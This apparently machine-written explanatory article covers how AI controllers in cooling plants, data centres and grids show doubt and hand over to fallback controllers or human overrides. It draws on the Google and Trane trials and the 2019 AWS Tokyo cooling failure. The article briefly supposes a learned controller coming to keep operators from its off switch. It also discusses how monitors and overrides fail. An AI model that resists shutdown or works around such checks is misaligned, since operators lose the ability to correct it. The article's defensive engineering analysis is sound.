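# How AI embedded in buildings, grids and sensor networks should signal doubt and accept correction

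## Infrastructure AI without a conversational interface

Interfaceless AI acts through equipment and does not converse with the people it affects or the people who oversee it. Such systems choose water temperatures for cooling plants, help manage power networks and monitor sensor networks for faults. Engineers call the machinery operational technology, which NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) defines as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment. Its examples include building automation, transport systems and environmental monitoring. A chatbot can tell a user that its answer may be wrong, and the user can type a correction. An AI system that sets the temperature of chilled water has to signal doubt through the plant and its instruments, and people have to use the same equipment to correct it.

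### The control loop in an office cooling plant

An office tower might be cooled by a water-cooled chiller plant. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests on this kind of plant of a learning system built by DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane. Chilled water flows to coils in the building, and fans blow warm room air across them, which cools the air and warms the water. The water returns to the plant room, where a chiller, which is a large refrigeration machine, moves the heat into a separate water loop. Cooling towers outside then release the heat to the atmosphere.

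A control loop keeps the chilled water at the right temperature. A sensor measures the water leaving the chiller, and a controller, the software that reads sensors and commands equipment, compares the reading with a setpoint, the target value. If the setpoint is 7 °C and the reading is 8 °C, the controller sends a command to an actuator, a device such as a valve motor that makes a physical change. The water cools, and the comparison runs again. The usual method is PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control, which adds together corrections for the present error, the accumulated error and the speed at which the error is changing. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes PID controllers as the most widely adopted in industry because they are simple, robust and cheap.

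This loop does not check whether 7 °C is a sensible target or whether the temperature sensor is accurate. If the sensor reads two degrees low, the loop will hold the water at 9 °C while the display shows 7 °C.

Programmable logic controllers (small industrial computers) or their building equivalents run the control loops on each machine. Above them, a building management system collects readings from the whole site, shows them to operators and sends setpoints down to the controllers. Power and water networks use a similar system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). In a conventional plant, the setpoints come from a Sequence of Operations, a set of rules that engineers write in advance for decisions such as when to start another chiller.

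An AI optimiser added on top makes those choices instead. The one Luo and colleagues tested took in 50 measurements every five minutes and returned a 12-part action of setpoints and on/off commands. It was designed to minimise the plant's energy use while keeping temperatures and other readings within limits. The building management system ran safety checks on each action and could alter it before it reached the equipment, so the chillers did not always do what the optimiser specified. The management system could also switch between the optimiser and its own rules, which served as a complete backup controller.

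Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues list other arrangements, in which a learning system tunes the settings of a PID loop, replaces the loop, works with a model-based planner, or generates setpoints and schedules for lower-level controllers. The choice matters a good deal for oversight. If operators switch off an optimiser that only supplies setpoints, the underlying loops keep running, but if they switch off a learned controller that has replaced the loop, no controller is left unless somebody kept the old one.

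### What the missing interface used to do

The operator of an "interfaceless" system, the person responsible for running the plant or network, may have many screens, but none of them explains the optimiser's choices. A screen shows that the chilled-water setpoint rose from 7 °C to 8.5 °C at 2:10 pm, but not why, how close the alternatives were, or whether the training data included a similar afternoon. An occupant, a person who lives or works in the building and has no role in running it, has no channel to the optimiser at all. If there is a thermostat on the wall, it adjusts only a local loop.

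Adding software that explains the optimiser's choices may help. But CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries, treats it as an open question whether explanation tools are adequate for such plants.

Interface designers ran into the underlying problem more than twenty years ago. In 2002 Bellotti, Back and colleagues, in *Making Sense of Sensing Systems*, looked at computers that take their input from gestures, tags or a person's location. They argued that an ordinary screen, keyboard and mouse quietly answer five questions, which they adapted from sociologists' studies of human conversation. Take the screen away and designers have to answer each one afresh. A cooling plant makes all five awkward:

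- **Address:** how does a person direct a command at this system and not at another? A keyboard belongs to one computer. In a plant with four chillers, a building management system and an optimiser, a switch marked "manual" might disconnect any of them.
- **Attention:** how does a person know that the system is receiving? A flashing cursor settles it on a screen. An optimiser reads its sensors all day and gives no sign of which readings count.
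- **Action:** how does a person specify what should happen? Menus list the options. An operator who wants gentler changes until the heatwave ends may find only a setpoint field and an off switch.
- **Alignment:** how does a person know that the system is doing the right thing? Typed letters appear at once. Room temperatures respond over many minutes, so a wrong command and a right one look alike at first.
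- **Accident:** how does a person avoid or recover from mistakes? Word processors have "undo". A chiller that has tripped does not.

Bellotti and colleagues applied these questions to research prototypes, including a children's book that plays sounds as hands pass over its pages, and found that the last question, on error, was handled least well. The designers of two of the prototypes had not mentioned the possibility of error. Bellotti and colleagues thought this was partly because errors in those systems had small consequences, and they expected more ambitious systems to need much more provision for error.

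Their framework assumes that a person starts the exchange. Infrastructure AI acts every few minutes without a request, and the person whose attention it needs may be looking at something else. This turns the five questions into three slightly different ones. How can the system show doubt to somebody who did not ask? When should it defer, leaving a decision to a person or a simpler controller? What makes an override (a human command that replaces the controller's action) work? Deferral has no real counterpart in the 2002 list because the prototypes made no decisions that anybody would have needed to reverse.

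### The channels that remain

Without conversation, six channels are left. Five carry information from the system to people, and the physical switch carries commands the other way.

| Channel | What it can carry | Operator | Occupant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm: a signal that asks an operator to act within a limited time | Something needs action now | Perceives it, if it stands out from other alarms | Does not perceive it |
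| Status light | Which controller is in charge, normal or degraded running | Sees it at the panel or on screen | Sees it only if someone mounts one in the room |
| Logged confidence | A number stored with each decision | Finds it by looking, often afterwards | Has no access |
| Cautious action | Smaller changes, wider safety margins | Can hardly tell it from normal running | May feel the effect, without the reason |
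| Handover to a fallback controller | The optimiser no longer has a choice it can support | Notices, if the handover triggers a notice | Notices only a change in comfort |
| Physical switch | A command to stop or change mode | Can use it, if it is within reach | Can seldom reach one |

These channels demand very different amounts of attention. Alarms interrupt operators, who respond more slowly or stop responding if most alarms need no action, an effect known as alarm fatigue. A log interrupts nobody, so it rarely helps in time, but it is valuable to investigators. CISA recommends that logs give the AI an identity distinct from any human or machine user, so that investigators can tell who or what made each change.

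Cautious action is the most misleading of the six. It protects the plant even when nobody is watching, but it also hides the system's doubt. If a failing sensor causes the system to run the plant with wide margins for three weeks, the plant just looks slightly inefficient.

A fallback controller is a simpler, well-understood controller that takes over when the main one stops or people no longer trust it. Handing over to it is an action that also leaves a visible trace. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this arrangement in the Trane trials, where control went back to the existing Sequence of Operations whenever the optimiser had no safe action left. The fallback is only as good as those older rules. If it fails too, the last protection is the fail-safe state, which equipment is designed to enter automatically when control is lost.

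### Four sources of doubt

The right channel depends on what the doubt is about, and a single confidence number mixes together things that call for different people.

A faulty sensor needs a technician, or at least a second sensor to compare it against. The Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, more than 90% of data centre operators were very or mostly confident in their operational data. This figure measures trust rather than accuracy, and operators can trust a thermometer that reads two degrees low as much as an accurate one.

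Even when every sensor is right, a prediction may be unreliable because the situation is unlike the training data. The day may be hotter than any on record, or contractors may have replaced a chiller. Luo and colleagues estimated this kind of doubt with an ensemble of neural networks that shared a design but each had a different random start and a different ordering of the data. The networks' predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and spread apart where data are thin. This spread is useful, but it can miss a broken sensor that returns a plausible number, because every network receives the same wrong reading and they can all agree on a wrong prediction. A warning would be most useful during cascading failures and crises that go beyond a system's training assumptions, but Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI designed for uncertainty that statistics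 can represent struggles with these events.

Random variation, such as whether a conference room fills up or a cloud passes, remains even with perfect sensors and years of data. The sensible response is a safety margin. An alarm would be a mistake because the operator could do nothing with it.

What people want is also uncertain. Luo and colleagues could tolerate small breaches of their temperature limits, but they found it very hard to get anyone to quantify how bad a breach would be. Comfort standards also differ. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite both a conventional summer setpoint of 24 °C and an adaptive formula, T = 0.31 × T_out + 17.8, where T_out is the average outdoor temperature. When the outdoor average is 28 °C, the formula gives about 26.5 °C, which is 2.5 °C warmer than the conventional setpoint. Measuring the temperature can't show which standard is right, and once an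 engineer enters one of them as the limit, the optimiser has no record that they differ.

### What a confidence figure has to mean

A confidence figure helps an operator only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches the share of cases in which the system is right. Suppose an optimiser predicts 200 times, with 90% confidence each time, that the chilled water will stay within its limit for the next hour. If the water stays within the limit about 180 times, the system is well calibrated at that level. If it does so only 140 times, the true rate is 70% and the system is overconfident, so an operator who planned for one breach in ten gets three. If it does so 198 times, the system is underconfident and will hand over decisions it could have made.

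A system with a low error rate can still be poorly calibrated. CISA tells operators to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of true positives. For example, suppose 10 of the 8,640 five-minute readings in a 30-day month contain a real fault, and a detector catches 9 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It raises about 86 false alarms and 9 true ones. Although the detector classifies 99% of normal readings correctly, only about one alarm in eleven is real, so an accurate confidence label on each alarm would be 9%.

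Good calibration alone is not enough either. If about 0.1% of readings indicated faults, a detector that gave every reading a 0.1% chance of indicating one would be almost perfectly calibrated but useless, because it would never pick out the readings that matter. Engineers also measure calibration on past cases, so a good score from last summer is weak evidence that the detector's probabilities will be reliable on a day unlike any in the record.

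### How far AI controls infrastructure today

An advisory AI system recommends a setpoint or flags a worn bearing, and a person decides what to do. Other systems change the equipment's settings themselves. CISA urges more caution with these systems, since problems can grow before operators notice them.

Headline adoption figures tend not to separate AI that gives advice from AI that controls equipment. RCR Wireless (2026) reports a Cisco survey of more than 1,000 decision-makers in which 61% of industrial organisations run AI in live operations and 20% call their deployments mature. These figures do not make the distinction, and Cisco sells networking equipment to these firms. Deloitte's *AI in manufacturing* comes closer, although factories are not infrastructure. Of the companies it surveyed, 42% use machine learning, and 18% use physical AI or closed-loop systems, where the output feeds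 back into the process.

In the Uptime survey, data centre operators were more willing to let AI analyse data than control equipment. The survey asked what they would allow, not what they had installed. Donnellan and colleagues found that 71% would let a suitably trained AI analyse sensor data and prioritise alarms. Only 31% would let it control equipment settings such as cooling setpoints within fixed ranges, down from 35% a year earlier, and 16% would let it make configuration changes to mechanical and electrical equipment. The share who would permit no AI at all rose from 6% to 9%.

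There is still little public evidence on systems that act. The trials by Luo and colleagues cut energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes them as two live field experiments, not a broad rollout. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports that a learning controller cut energy use by 20.9% when it adjusted the thermostat setpoint in one occupied Indiana house for 30 days.

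There is less dispute that infrastructure is coming to rely more on AI. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, writes that power grids, data centres and factories are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and that some operators are exploring AI agents for battery, solar and wind farms. Lee runs Dragos, a company that sells security monitoring for such sites, which is a reason to discount these claims somewhat. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a December paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue that AI is becoming essential to energy grids, transport and communications in the United States faster than safeguards are appearing. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber threats that they still struggle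 with. They also argue that as AI displaces human labour, there are fewer opportunities to intervene in real time or reverse course, and adding them later costs more. This is a forecast about dependence, not a measure of how many plants AI now runs, but it is a good reason to settle how overrides work before the staff who could use them have gone.

Few organisations have experience with AI built for data centres, and Donnellan and colleagues add that those few are not eager to publish their results. Most detailed accounts of failure therefore come from conventional automation, in which controllers follow rules that engineers wrote. These accounts are still evidence about AI because the alarm lists, mode switches and control rooms are the same, and so are the limits of the people on shift. An operator who has seen a thousand false alarms will probably respond to the next alarm the same way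 whether a fixed threshold or a neural network triggered it. A manual switch that leaves a faulty controller in the circuit also fails for the same reason with either kind of controller.

The analogy does not extend to the controller's own workings. Engineers can read written rules line by line and, with patience, trace a bad command to its cause. A learned model can go wrong without a broken part or faulty line of code, and it can lose accuracy as the plant drifts from its training data. Engineers can also learn little from conventional incidents about corrigibility, which means that an AI system accepts correction or shutdown and does not work against it. A fixed rule contains no learned strategy that could come to favour keeping operators from using the switch.

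## Google's data centre cooling controller: discarding actions the model is unsure of

### From recommendations to direct control

Google first used machine learning in data centre cooling to make recommendations. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%*, describe how the company trained ensembles of neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors. One ensemble predicted power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a building's total energy use to the energy its computers use. Two more predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that each recommendation could be checked against the plant's limits. In a test at a live data centre, the recommendations cut cooling energy by 40%.

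People still had to carry out the recommendations. Operators learned from them, for example, that it was better to spread the cooling load over more machines. But they told the developers that following the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. By 2018 the system was controlling the cooling directly at several data centres, with operators supervising. Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that over nine months its improvement on the historical baseline grew from 12% to about 30%. The 40% figure came from a separate test, so the two are hard to compare.

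When operators had to carry out each recommendation themselves, they could also refuse it. Direct control removed that check along with the work, so another safeguard had to block the actions an operator would have refused.

Every five minutes, the new system's cloud software takes a snapshot of the sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The software picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that satisfies its safety constraints and sends it to the data centre. The local control system checks the command against its own constraints and then applies it. That makes 288 decisions a day, too many for a person to review one by one.

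### The eight safety mechanisms

Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms and describe most of them in one line each. The right-hand column of the table below gives a weakness that each mechanism leaves open.

| Mechanism | What it protects against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Actions whose effects the models predict poorly | All the models make the same mistake |
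| Two-layer verification, in the cloud and on site | A bad command from the optimiser, or a fault in one set of checks | Nobody wrote down the limit that matters |
| Continuous monitoring | Breaches that the predictions missed | A faulty sensor hides the breach |
| Constant communication between cloud and plant | Decisions based on old readings, and commands that never arrive | The link drops at a bad moment |
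| Automatic failover to a neutral state | An AI that stays in charge after breaking a constraint | The failover comes too late |
| Smooth transfer | Sudden changes that strain equipment | A gradual change takes time that the plant may not have |
| Rules and heuristics as backup | A plant with no controller | The old rules do not fit the situation |
| Human override | Whatever the automatic checks miss | Nobody notices that it is time to use it |

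Under two-layer verification, operators define in advance the constraints that the cloud software applies, and the local system applies its own set even if the cloud software is wrong. Operators can also override any AI action, and when they leave AI mode, the older rules take over.

Only uncertainty estimation deals with the AI's own doubt. The other seven would be just as useful for a controller that was always certain.

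### Screening actions by disagreement

Google's system calculates its confidence that each possible action is a good one and discards those with low confidence. Gamble and Gao do not give the formula. A common measure is the spread of an ensemble's predictions. Suppose five models predict the temperature of a server room under two possible actions, and the limit is 26 °C.

| | Action A | Action B |
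|---|---|---|
| Five predictions (°C) | 24.1, 24.3, 24.2, 24.0, 24.4 | 23.0, 26.5, 22.1, 25.9, 23.5 |
| Mean | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| Standard deviation | 0.14 | 1.70 |
| Mean plus two standard deviations | 24.5 | 27.6 |
| Result with a 26 °C limit | Passes | Fails |

The standard deviation measures how widely the predictions scatter around their mean. A controller that used only the means would treat the two actions as equally safe, but one that applied a margin of two standard deviations would keep A and discard B.

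Luo and colleagues, whose trials with Trane came up earlier, do publish their rule. It keeps an action only if

μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the mean prediction for a reading such as water temperature, σ is the standard deviation across the models, u is the upper limit and α sets the size of the margin. They used ten models and set α to 1. With α = 1, action B in the example would score 25.9 °C and just pass, although one of the five models predicts a breach.

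If prediction errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation equal to the models' disagreement, an action that only just passed the rule would breach the limit about 16% of the time with α = 1 and about 2% with α = 2. These percentages mean little unless engineers have calibrated the disagreement against past errors.

In the Trane trials, the controller considered up to 100,000 candidate actions at each step and predicted their effects 15 minutes ahead. After screening them for safety, it usually chose the action with the lowest predicted energy use, again penalising uncertainty in the prediction. In 5% of decisions it instead favoured actions whose energy use was uncertain, because trying them would produce data that the models lacked. The controller made 288 decisions a day, so about 14 of them were experiments on a working plant. These experiments still had to pass the safety screen,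 but an operator can't tell from a setpoint whether it is an experiment.

Such a large search also makes the screen's errors more serious. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 candidates would make the water too warm, and the screen catches 99% of them. The remaining 100 are likely to rank well, because an action that cools too little often uses less energy. A screen that does well on a random sample of actions can therefore do much worse on the ones that reach the plant.

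### What the live trials tested

Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres, which makes their trials the closest public test of the method. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, however, does not count Google's own controller as confirmed reinforcement learning (learning a control strategy from the results of actions) without a public primary source that establishes it.

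At both sites, the AI and the existing rules ran the plant on alternate days for three months. The researchers left out the two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The 9% saving came from a university plant and the 13% saving from a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The AI kept within its limits about as often as the existing rules did. It saved less on hot days with heavy loads, when the equipment was running near capacity and the AI had fewer choices.

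These are good results for the controller as a whole, but the trials do not show how much the screening contributed, including how many breaches it prevented. The researchers had no time to run versions with and without each feature, since the weather and the equipment kept changing.

During development, the networks often ignored the action and predicted from the other readings, because the old rules that produced their training records had made such repetitive choices. These networks still scored well on past data. If all ten networks ignore the action, they can agree closely about every candidate, good or bad, which leaves the screen no disagreement to detect. Luo and colleagues found the fault by changing one action at a time and checking whether the prediction moved as cooling engineers expected. They built a few dozen of these expected relationships into a test, and its overall score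 became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

### Handing over while the backup can still recover

The Trane controller gave up control if it had no acceptable action left or if it had broken a constraint by more than a tolerable amount. Staff on either side could also disable it if its recommendations made them uncomfortable, and Trane then had to flip a switch by hand before the AI could resume.

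Engineers call the general pattern the Simplex architecture, a form of runtime assurance (checking a system's safety while it operates). *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a safe controller, and a monitor that chooses which one is in control. The architecture's original purpose was to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller does not need to do everything the other one does. In a data centre, it could run every chiller hard regardless of the electricity cost.

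The monitor has to hand over control early enough for the backup to recover the system. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes the Simplex design as switching control when the system approaches an unsafe region. How close the system can safely get depends on the backup's region of attraction, the set of conditions from which the backup can bring the system back to its target. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, explain that the region engineers can certify for the backup limits how freely the main controller can act. Their method, developed for mobile robots, uses several backups and switches between them according to the circumstances.

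An example with a server room shows the timing. Suppose the room must not exceed 27 °C, a bad command makes it warm by 0.5 °C per minute, and the backup needs four minutes to stop the rise. The room will warm by another 2 °C after the handover. If the monitor checks once a minute, it may also notice the problem a minute late, which adds 0.5 °C. The latest safe handover temperature is

27 − 0.5 × (4 + 1) = 24.5 °C

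If the monitor checks only every five minutes, the handover point is 27 − 0.5 × (4 + 5) = 22.5 °C. A room that normally runs at 24 °C would then always be above it, so the AI would never be in charge. The optimiser can decide every five minutes, but the monitor in this room has to check more often.

A real room does not warm at a constant rate. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes a more general method called real-time reachability, which analyses how the plant could behave from its present state and bases the switch on the result.

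By this standard, Google's failover looks late. Gamble and Gao write that it happens if the AI violates the safety constraints, and the Trane system waited for a breach larger than the tolerance. Both designs can still be safe if the constraints lie well inside the limits of the equipment. For example, a failover at 24.5 °C, which already violates the constraint, still protects a room with a real limit of 27 °C. An engineer therefore has to know the margin between the constraint and the real limit, and Google has not published that for its data centres.

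The recovery time can also be much longer than a few minutes. At the Trane sites, chillers were not supposed to turn on and off more than once every two hours. If an optimiser shut a chiller down and then handed over control, a backup that obeyed the same rule might have to wait before restarting it. A model that predicts only 15 minutes ahead cannot predict a shortage an hour later. To deal with this, Luo and colleagues used written rules instead of the learned model to set the number of running chillers.

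A Simplex monitor does not need the AI to recognise its own uncertainty, but it does need correct sensor readings and a working backup. Backups sometimes fail, as one did at a Tokyo data centre in 2019. Confidence screening can act earlier, before a bad command reaches the plant, but it depends on the models disagreeing when they are wrong. There is good reason to use both methods because they fail in different ways.

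### What the operator does not see

Like other cautious action, discarding uncertain candidate actions hides the system's doubt from the operator. Suppose 60,000 candidates pass the screen on a normal afternoon and 400 pass during a heatwave. The operator sees one new setpoint in each case, and may see no sign of trouble until no candidates pass and the system hands over control.

A log could record how many candidate actions passed, which limit removed the most, and how far the models disagreed about the chosen action. Operators would be able to tell from a steady fall in the number of passing candidates that a handover was coming. An alarm at every dip would add to alarm fatigue, so the system would need a limit on its warnings, like the one a power grid competition imposed on its agents.

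The log should also give the reason for each handover. Luo and colleagues had to satisfy 59 constraints on actions and 24 on sensor readings, and some of them turned out to conflict. At times no action could satisfy them all, however certain the controller's predictions were. An operator who saw only the handover might have suspected the model when the mistake was in the list of constraints.

Good decisions can also look odd. Dan Fuenffinger, a Google operator, said it was amazing to see the AI use winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. An operator might also read unusually cold water as a sign of a stuck valve. Showing the AI's confidence beside the temperature reading would at least tell the operator whether the models consistently predicted a benefit from the colder water.

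Sensor faults are harder to catch, because all ten models learn from the same readings. At one of the Trane sites, the temperature sensors inside the chillers read 2 °F higher than the main sensor on the supply pipe. The limit of 45 °F applied to the main sensor, so the optimiser learned to set the chillers to 47 °F, which brought the main reading to 45 °F. This saved energy and was correct if the main sensor was accurate. But if the main sensor was reading low, the water was 2 °F too warm, and all ten models would still have predicted that it met the limit.

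*Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin* (2026) cites work on biased temperature sensors in which the control loop can mask the signs of a fault or move them elsewhere. Adding more networks of the same kind would not help much. *Synergistic Simplex* argues that redundant copies can share a design fault, so it is better to combine different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. A simple cross-check was possible at the Trane plant. When only one chiller is running, its outlet sensor and the sensor on the common pipe measure nearly the same water, so a lasting gap between their readings means that at least one sensor needs attention.

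Narrow limits reduce the harm from all of these errors, but they also reduce the savings. Google kept its controller within a narrower range than the plant allowed and planned to widen it as the technology matured. At the Trane sites, the old rule-based controls sometimes took actions that the AI's constraints prohibited. The AI would have chosen the same actions if it could, so the engineers relaxed the constraints. Tight limits are a reasonable starting point, but somebody has to review them, or the plant may keep losing savings to limits that are tighter than necessary.

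### Uncertainty and handover in recent building control

In *A Safe and Data-efficient Model-based Reinforcement Learning System for HVAC Control*, Ding, An and colleagues (2024) measured this trade-off in simulation. Their heating and cooling controller discards a plan if the uncertainty of its first step is above a threshold. If every plan is too uncertain, a conventional rule-based controller takes over. On average, their system had 12% fewer comfort violations than earlier learning systems of its type. In the Pittsburgh test, a tighter threshold reduced violations by roughly a seventh and raised energy use by less than 1%, from about 1,124 to 1,134 kWh.

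Engineers set this threshold as an acceptable prediction error in degrees, and the software uses past data to convert it into the model's measure of uncertainty. This conversion was necessary because the same 0.5 °C tolerance corresponded to an uncertainty threshold of 0.3 in Pittsburgh, 0.5 in New York and 1.0 in Tucson. Copying a threshold from one building to another could make the controller discard far too many actions or far too few.

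On one simulated winter day, the rule-based controller took over for 26 of 85 steps. Ding and colleagues credit two of those handovers, in the late afternoon and evening, with preventing 135 minutes of discomfort. If each handover had triggered a message, an operator would have received 26 in a day for one small building.

The study also tested how well disagreement among five neural networks identified prediction errors above 1 °C. It detected between 69% and 83% of them in five of the six tests, but only 16% in the Pittsburgh test in July. The researchers' own method detected almost all of the errors in that test, but only about 6% of its warnings were correct. Neither result would be good enough for an alarm, though the researchers' method might be acceptable for a silent handover, where a false warning wastes a little energy but doesn't interrupt anyone.

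*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes a more direct way to choose the threshold, for use in power networks. A learned controller hands uncertain situations to a conventional optimiser that works within the same network limits. The designers choose what share of critical situations they are willing to miss, and calibration data determine the threshold. If they choose 5%, about 95% of the critical cases in those data will go to the optimiser. Because the calibration relies on past cases, that figure may not hold in a storm that damages several lines at once.

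In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) test candidate control policies in a digital twin, a simulation kept up to date with live sensor data, and experts verify the policies before they are used. In case studies on a real data centre's cooling system, this method saved up to 4.09% of energy without breaking service agreements. It restores some of the human review that Google's operators gave up, but with far less work, because people check each policy rather than every command. However, a twin that uses data from a faulty sensor can repeat the sensor's error.

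*LC-Opt* (2025) proposes a "shadow mode" for liquid cooling in data centres. The AI would read live data and make decisions, but the system would only log them and compare them with the existing controller's. Operators could see how often the two differ, and how confident the AI is when they do. They would not see how the AI's choices would have affected the plant, so the next stage is limited control of non-critical equipment.

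Controllers built on language models are at an earlier stage. In *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies published up to March 2026 and judged none ready for industry to adopt. Only four had reached a pilot. The prototypes for controlling equipment had no formal layer of constraints between the model's output and the machines. The review's minimum requirements include hard-coded limits outside the language model, a log of overrides, and a backup controller or operator override that works without the model.

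*ThermoLLM* (Bhatt, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a newer system tested only in simulation, has some of these protections. It uses a language model to set heating and cooling temperatures for five zones every 15 minutes. Simple rules take over if the model's answer has the wrong format, breaks a temperature limit or never arrives. The system logs which controller supplied each action. It also gives the model both its proposed action and the one the building received, so that its next decision can take the correction into account.

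The rules took over in about 0.07% of steps, or roughly once every two weeks. This rate reflects whether the output was valid and is little guide to whether the decisions were good. Across the six test scenarios, between 5% and 21% of readings from occupied rooms were outside the comfort range. A cooling setpoint of 30 °C for a crowded meeting room would pass the checks, because 30 °C is within the permitted range. The design has no mechanism for handing control to the rules when the model is unsure.

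The model also has to write a justification for each zone's temperatures. An operator could read this, whereas Google's operators got no such explanation when their controller discarded an action. But Neubauer and colleagues warn that a language model's explanation of a control decision can be coherent, persuasive and wrong, and that non-experts will find the error hard to detect. They recommend that researchers test calibration and measure uncertainty directly, and check whether the model gives the same answer when the prompt is reworded.

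## The 2019 Tokyo data centre failure: a manual override that did not work

On 23 August 2019, part of a data centre in Tokyo overheated, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) servers there began to shut down. The cooling control system had failed, and neither the automatic switch to maximum cooling nor the manual override, called "purge", worked in the part that overheated. The control system was conventional automation, not AI, but Google's AI cooling controller also relies on an automatic failover and a human override. An AI system can accept a command to stop and still leave a plant in danger if the equipment that should take over does not respond.

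### How the cooling failed

The control system ran on several host computers so that it could keep running if one failed. It used an outside supplier's code to communicate with fans, chillers and temperature sensors, some directly and others through the programmable logic controllers (PLCs) on individual machines. The sequence below comes from Amazon's post-event summary (2019).

1. Just before the failure, the control system was moving its work away from one of the hosts. The new host needed up-to-date information about the plant, so the system began exchanging messages with other control systems and with the cooling equipment.
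2. A bug in the supplier's code caused far too many of these messages, and the control system stopped responding.
3. The cooling units should then have gone to maximum cooling until the control system came back. In most of the data centre they did, but in a small part of it they shut down.
4. Operators tried to put the affected areas into purge mode, which bypasses the control system and quickly blows out hot air. This also failed.
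5. The temperature rose, and servers powered off as they became too hot.
6. Staff had to inspect and reset every affected piece of equipment by hand and set it to maximum cooling. They found that the PLCs for some of the air handling units, which move cooled air through the rooms, had stopped responding too. After they reset these PLCs, the temperature began to fall.

The trigger was a routine step in a feature meant to make the control system more reliable.

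| Japan time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:36 | Overheated servers begin to shut down |
| 13:18 | AWS tells customers that it is investigating connection problems |
| 13:21 | Some requests for new virtual servers begin to fail |
| 14:27 | AWS tells customers that it has found the root cause |
| 15:21 | Cooling returns |
| 16:05 | Customers can start new virtual servers in the affected zone again |
| 18:30 | The vast majority of affected servers and storage volumes are working |

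The entries for 13:18 and 14:27 come from status notices that TechWave (2019), a Japanese technology site, reproduced that afternoon. Amazon gives no time for the loss of the control system or for the purge attempt, so the public record does not show how long the operators had before the first servers failed. Cooling was restored 2 hours and 45 minutes after the first servers failed.

The heat affected a small percentage of the servers in one availability zone, a group of one or more data centres that AWS keeps separate from its others. Storage slowed down, and AWS had to retire some of the damaged hardware. The incident also affected AWS's automatic scaling service, which starts extra servers when demand rises. A launch feature it relied on began failing across the whole Tokyo region at 13:21, and engineers fixed it at 14:51. Amazon first wrote that customers who had spread their applications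 over several zones stayed online throughout. Three days later it added that a few of them had seen unexpected errors.

### Why both protections failed together

Purge mode bypassed the control system but still needed working PLCs, as did the automatic switch to maximum cooling. Amazon states that the failed PLCs stopped both modes from working. It traces the PLC and control system failures to the same bug and its after-effects, which it was still investigating with its suppliers when it published its account. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several protections that looked separate.

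A shared component can make two protections much more likely to fail together. Suppose maximum cooling and purge each fail on 1% of the occasions when the plant needs them. If the failures are independent, both fail on 0.01 × 0.01 of those occasions, or one in 10,000. Now suppose that half of each mode's failures come from a PLC that both modes use. The PLC alone then disables both on 0.5% of occasions, or one in 200. The two modes now fail together 50 times as often, but an engineer who tested each separately would still measure a failure rate of about 1%.

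Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the PLC is no more likely to fail in an emergency than at other times. In Tokyo, the bug that created the need for the backups apparently also disabled the PLCs. Purge tests on quiet days, with every PLC working, could have succeeded every time. Even during the failure, the switch to maximum cooling worked in most of the building, so a test in one randomly chosen room would probably have found nothing wrong.

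Extra cooling units did not help either. Amazon describes the failed cooling systems as redundant, but spare units provide little protection if they all depend on controllers that have failed.

Cooling is also hard to make fail-safe. A lift can have a brake that a spring closes when the power fails, so its safe state needs no electricity or computer. A data centre's safe state is fans and chillers running hard, which needs both power and some form of control. The protection that did work in Tokyo, shutting down the overheated servers, did not need the cooling controllers. It limited the damage by cutting off the service that the cooling was there to protect.

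### What an override needs

An override needs a path to the equipment that avoids anything likely to fail along with the main controller. Amazon addressed this by changing the air handling units so that purge mode would bypass the PLCs completely, as it already did in the company's newest designs. Its other two repairs did not address it. Amazon switched off the failover mode that had triggered the bug, which prevents the same fault from recurring but does not protect against a different one. It also trained local staff to recognise the problem and reset the equipment before customers noticed, which depends on people acting quickly.

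For an AI optimiser, engineers would have to trace the "off" command all the way to the motor. If the optimiser, its fallback controller and the operator's manual screen all send commands through the same PLC, switching off the AI changes which software issues the commands, but they still depend on that PLC to reach the equipment.

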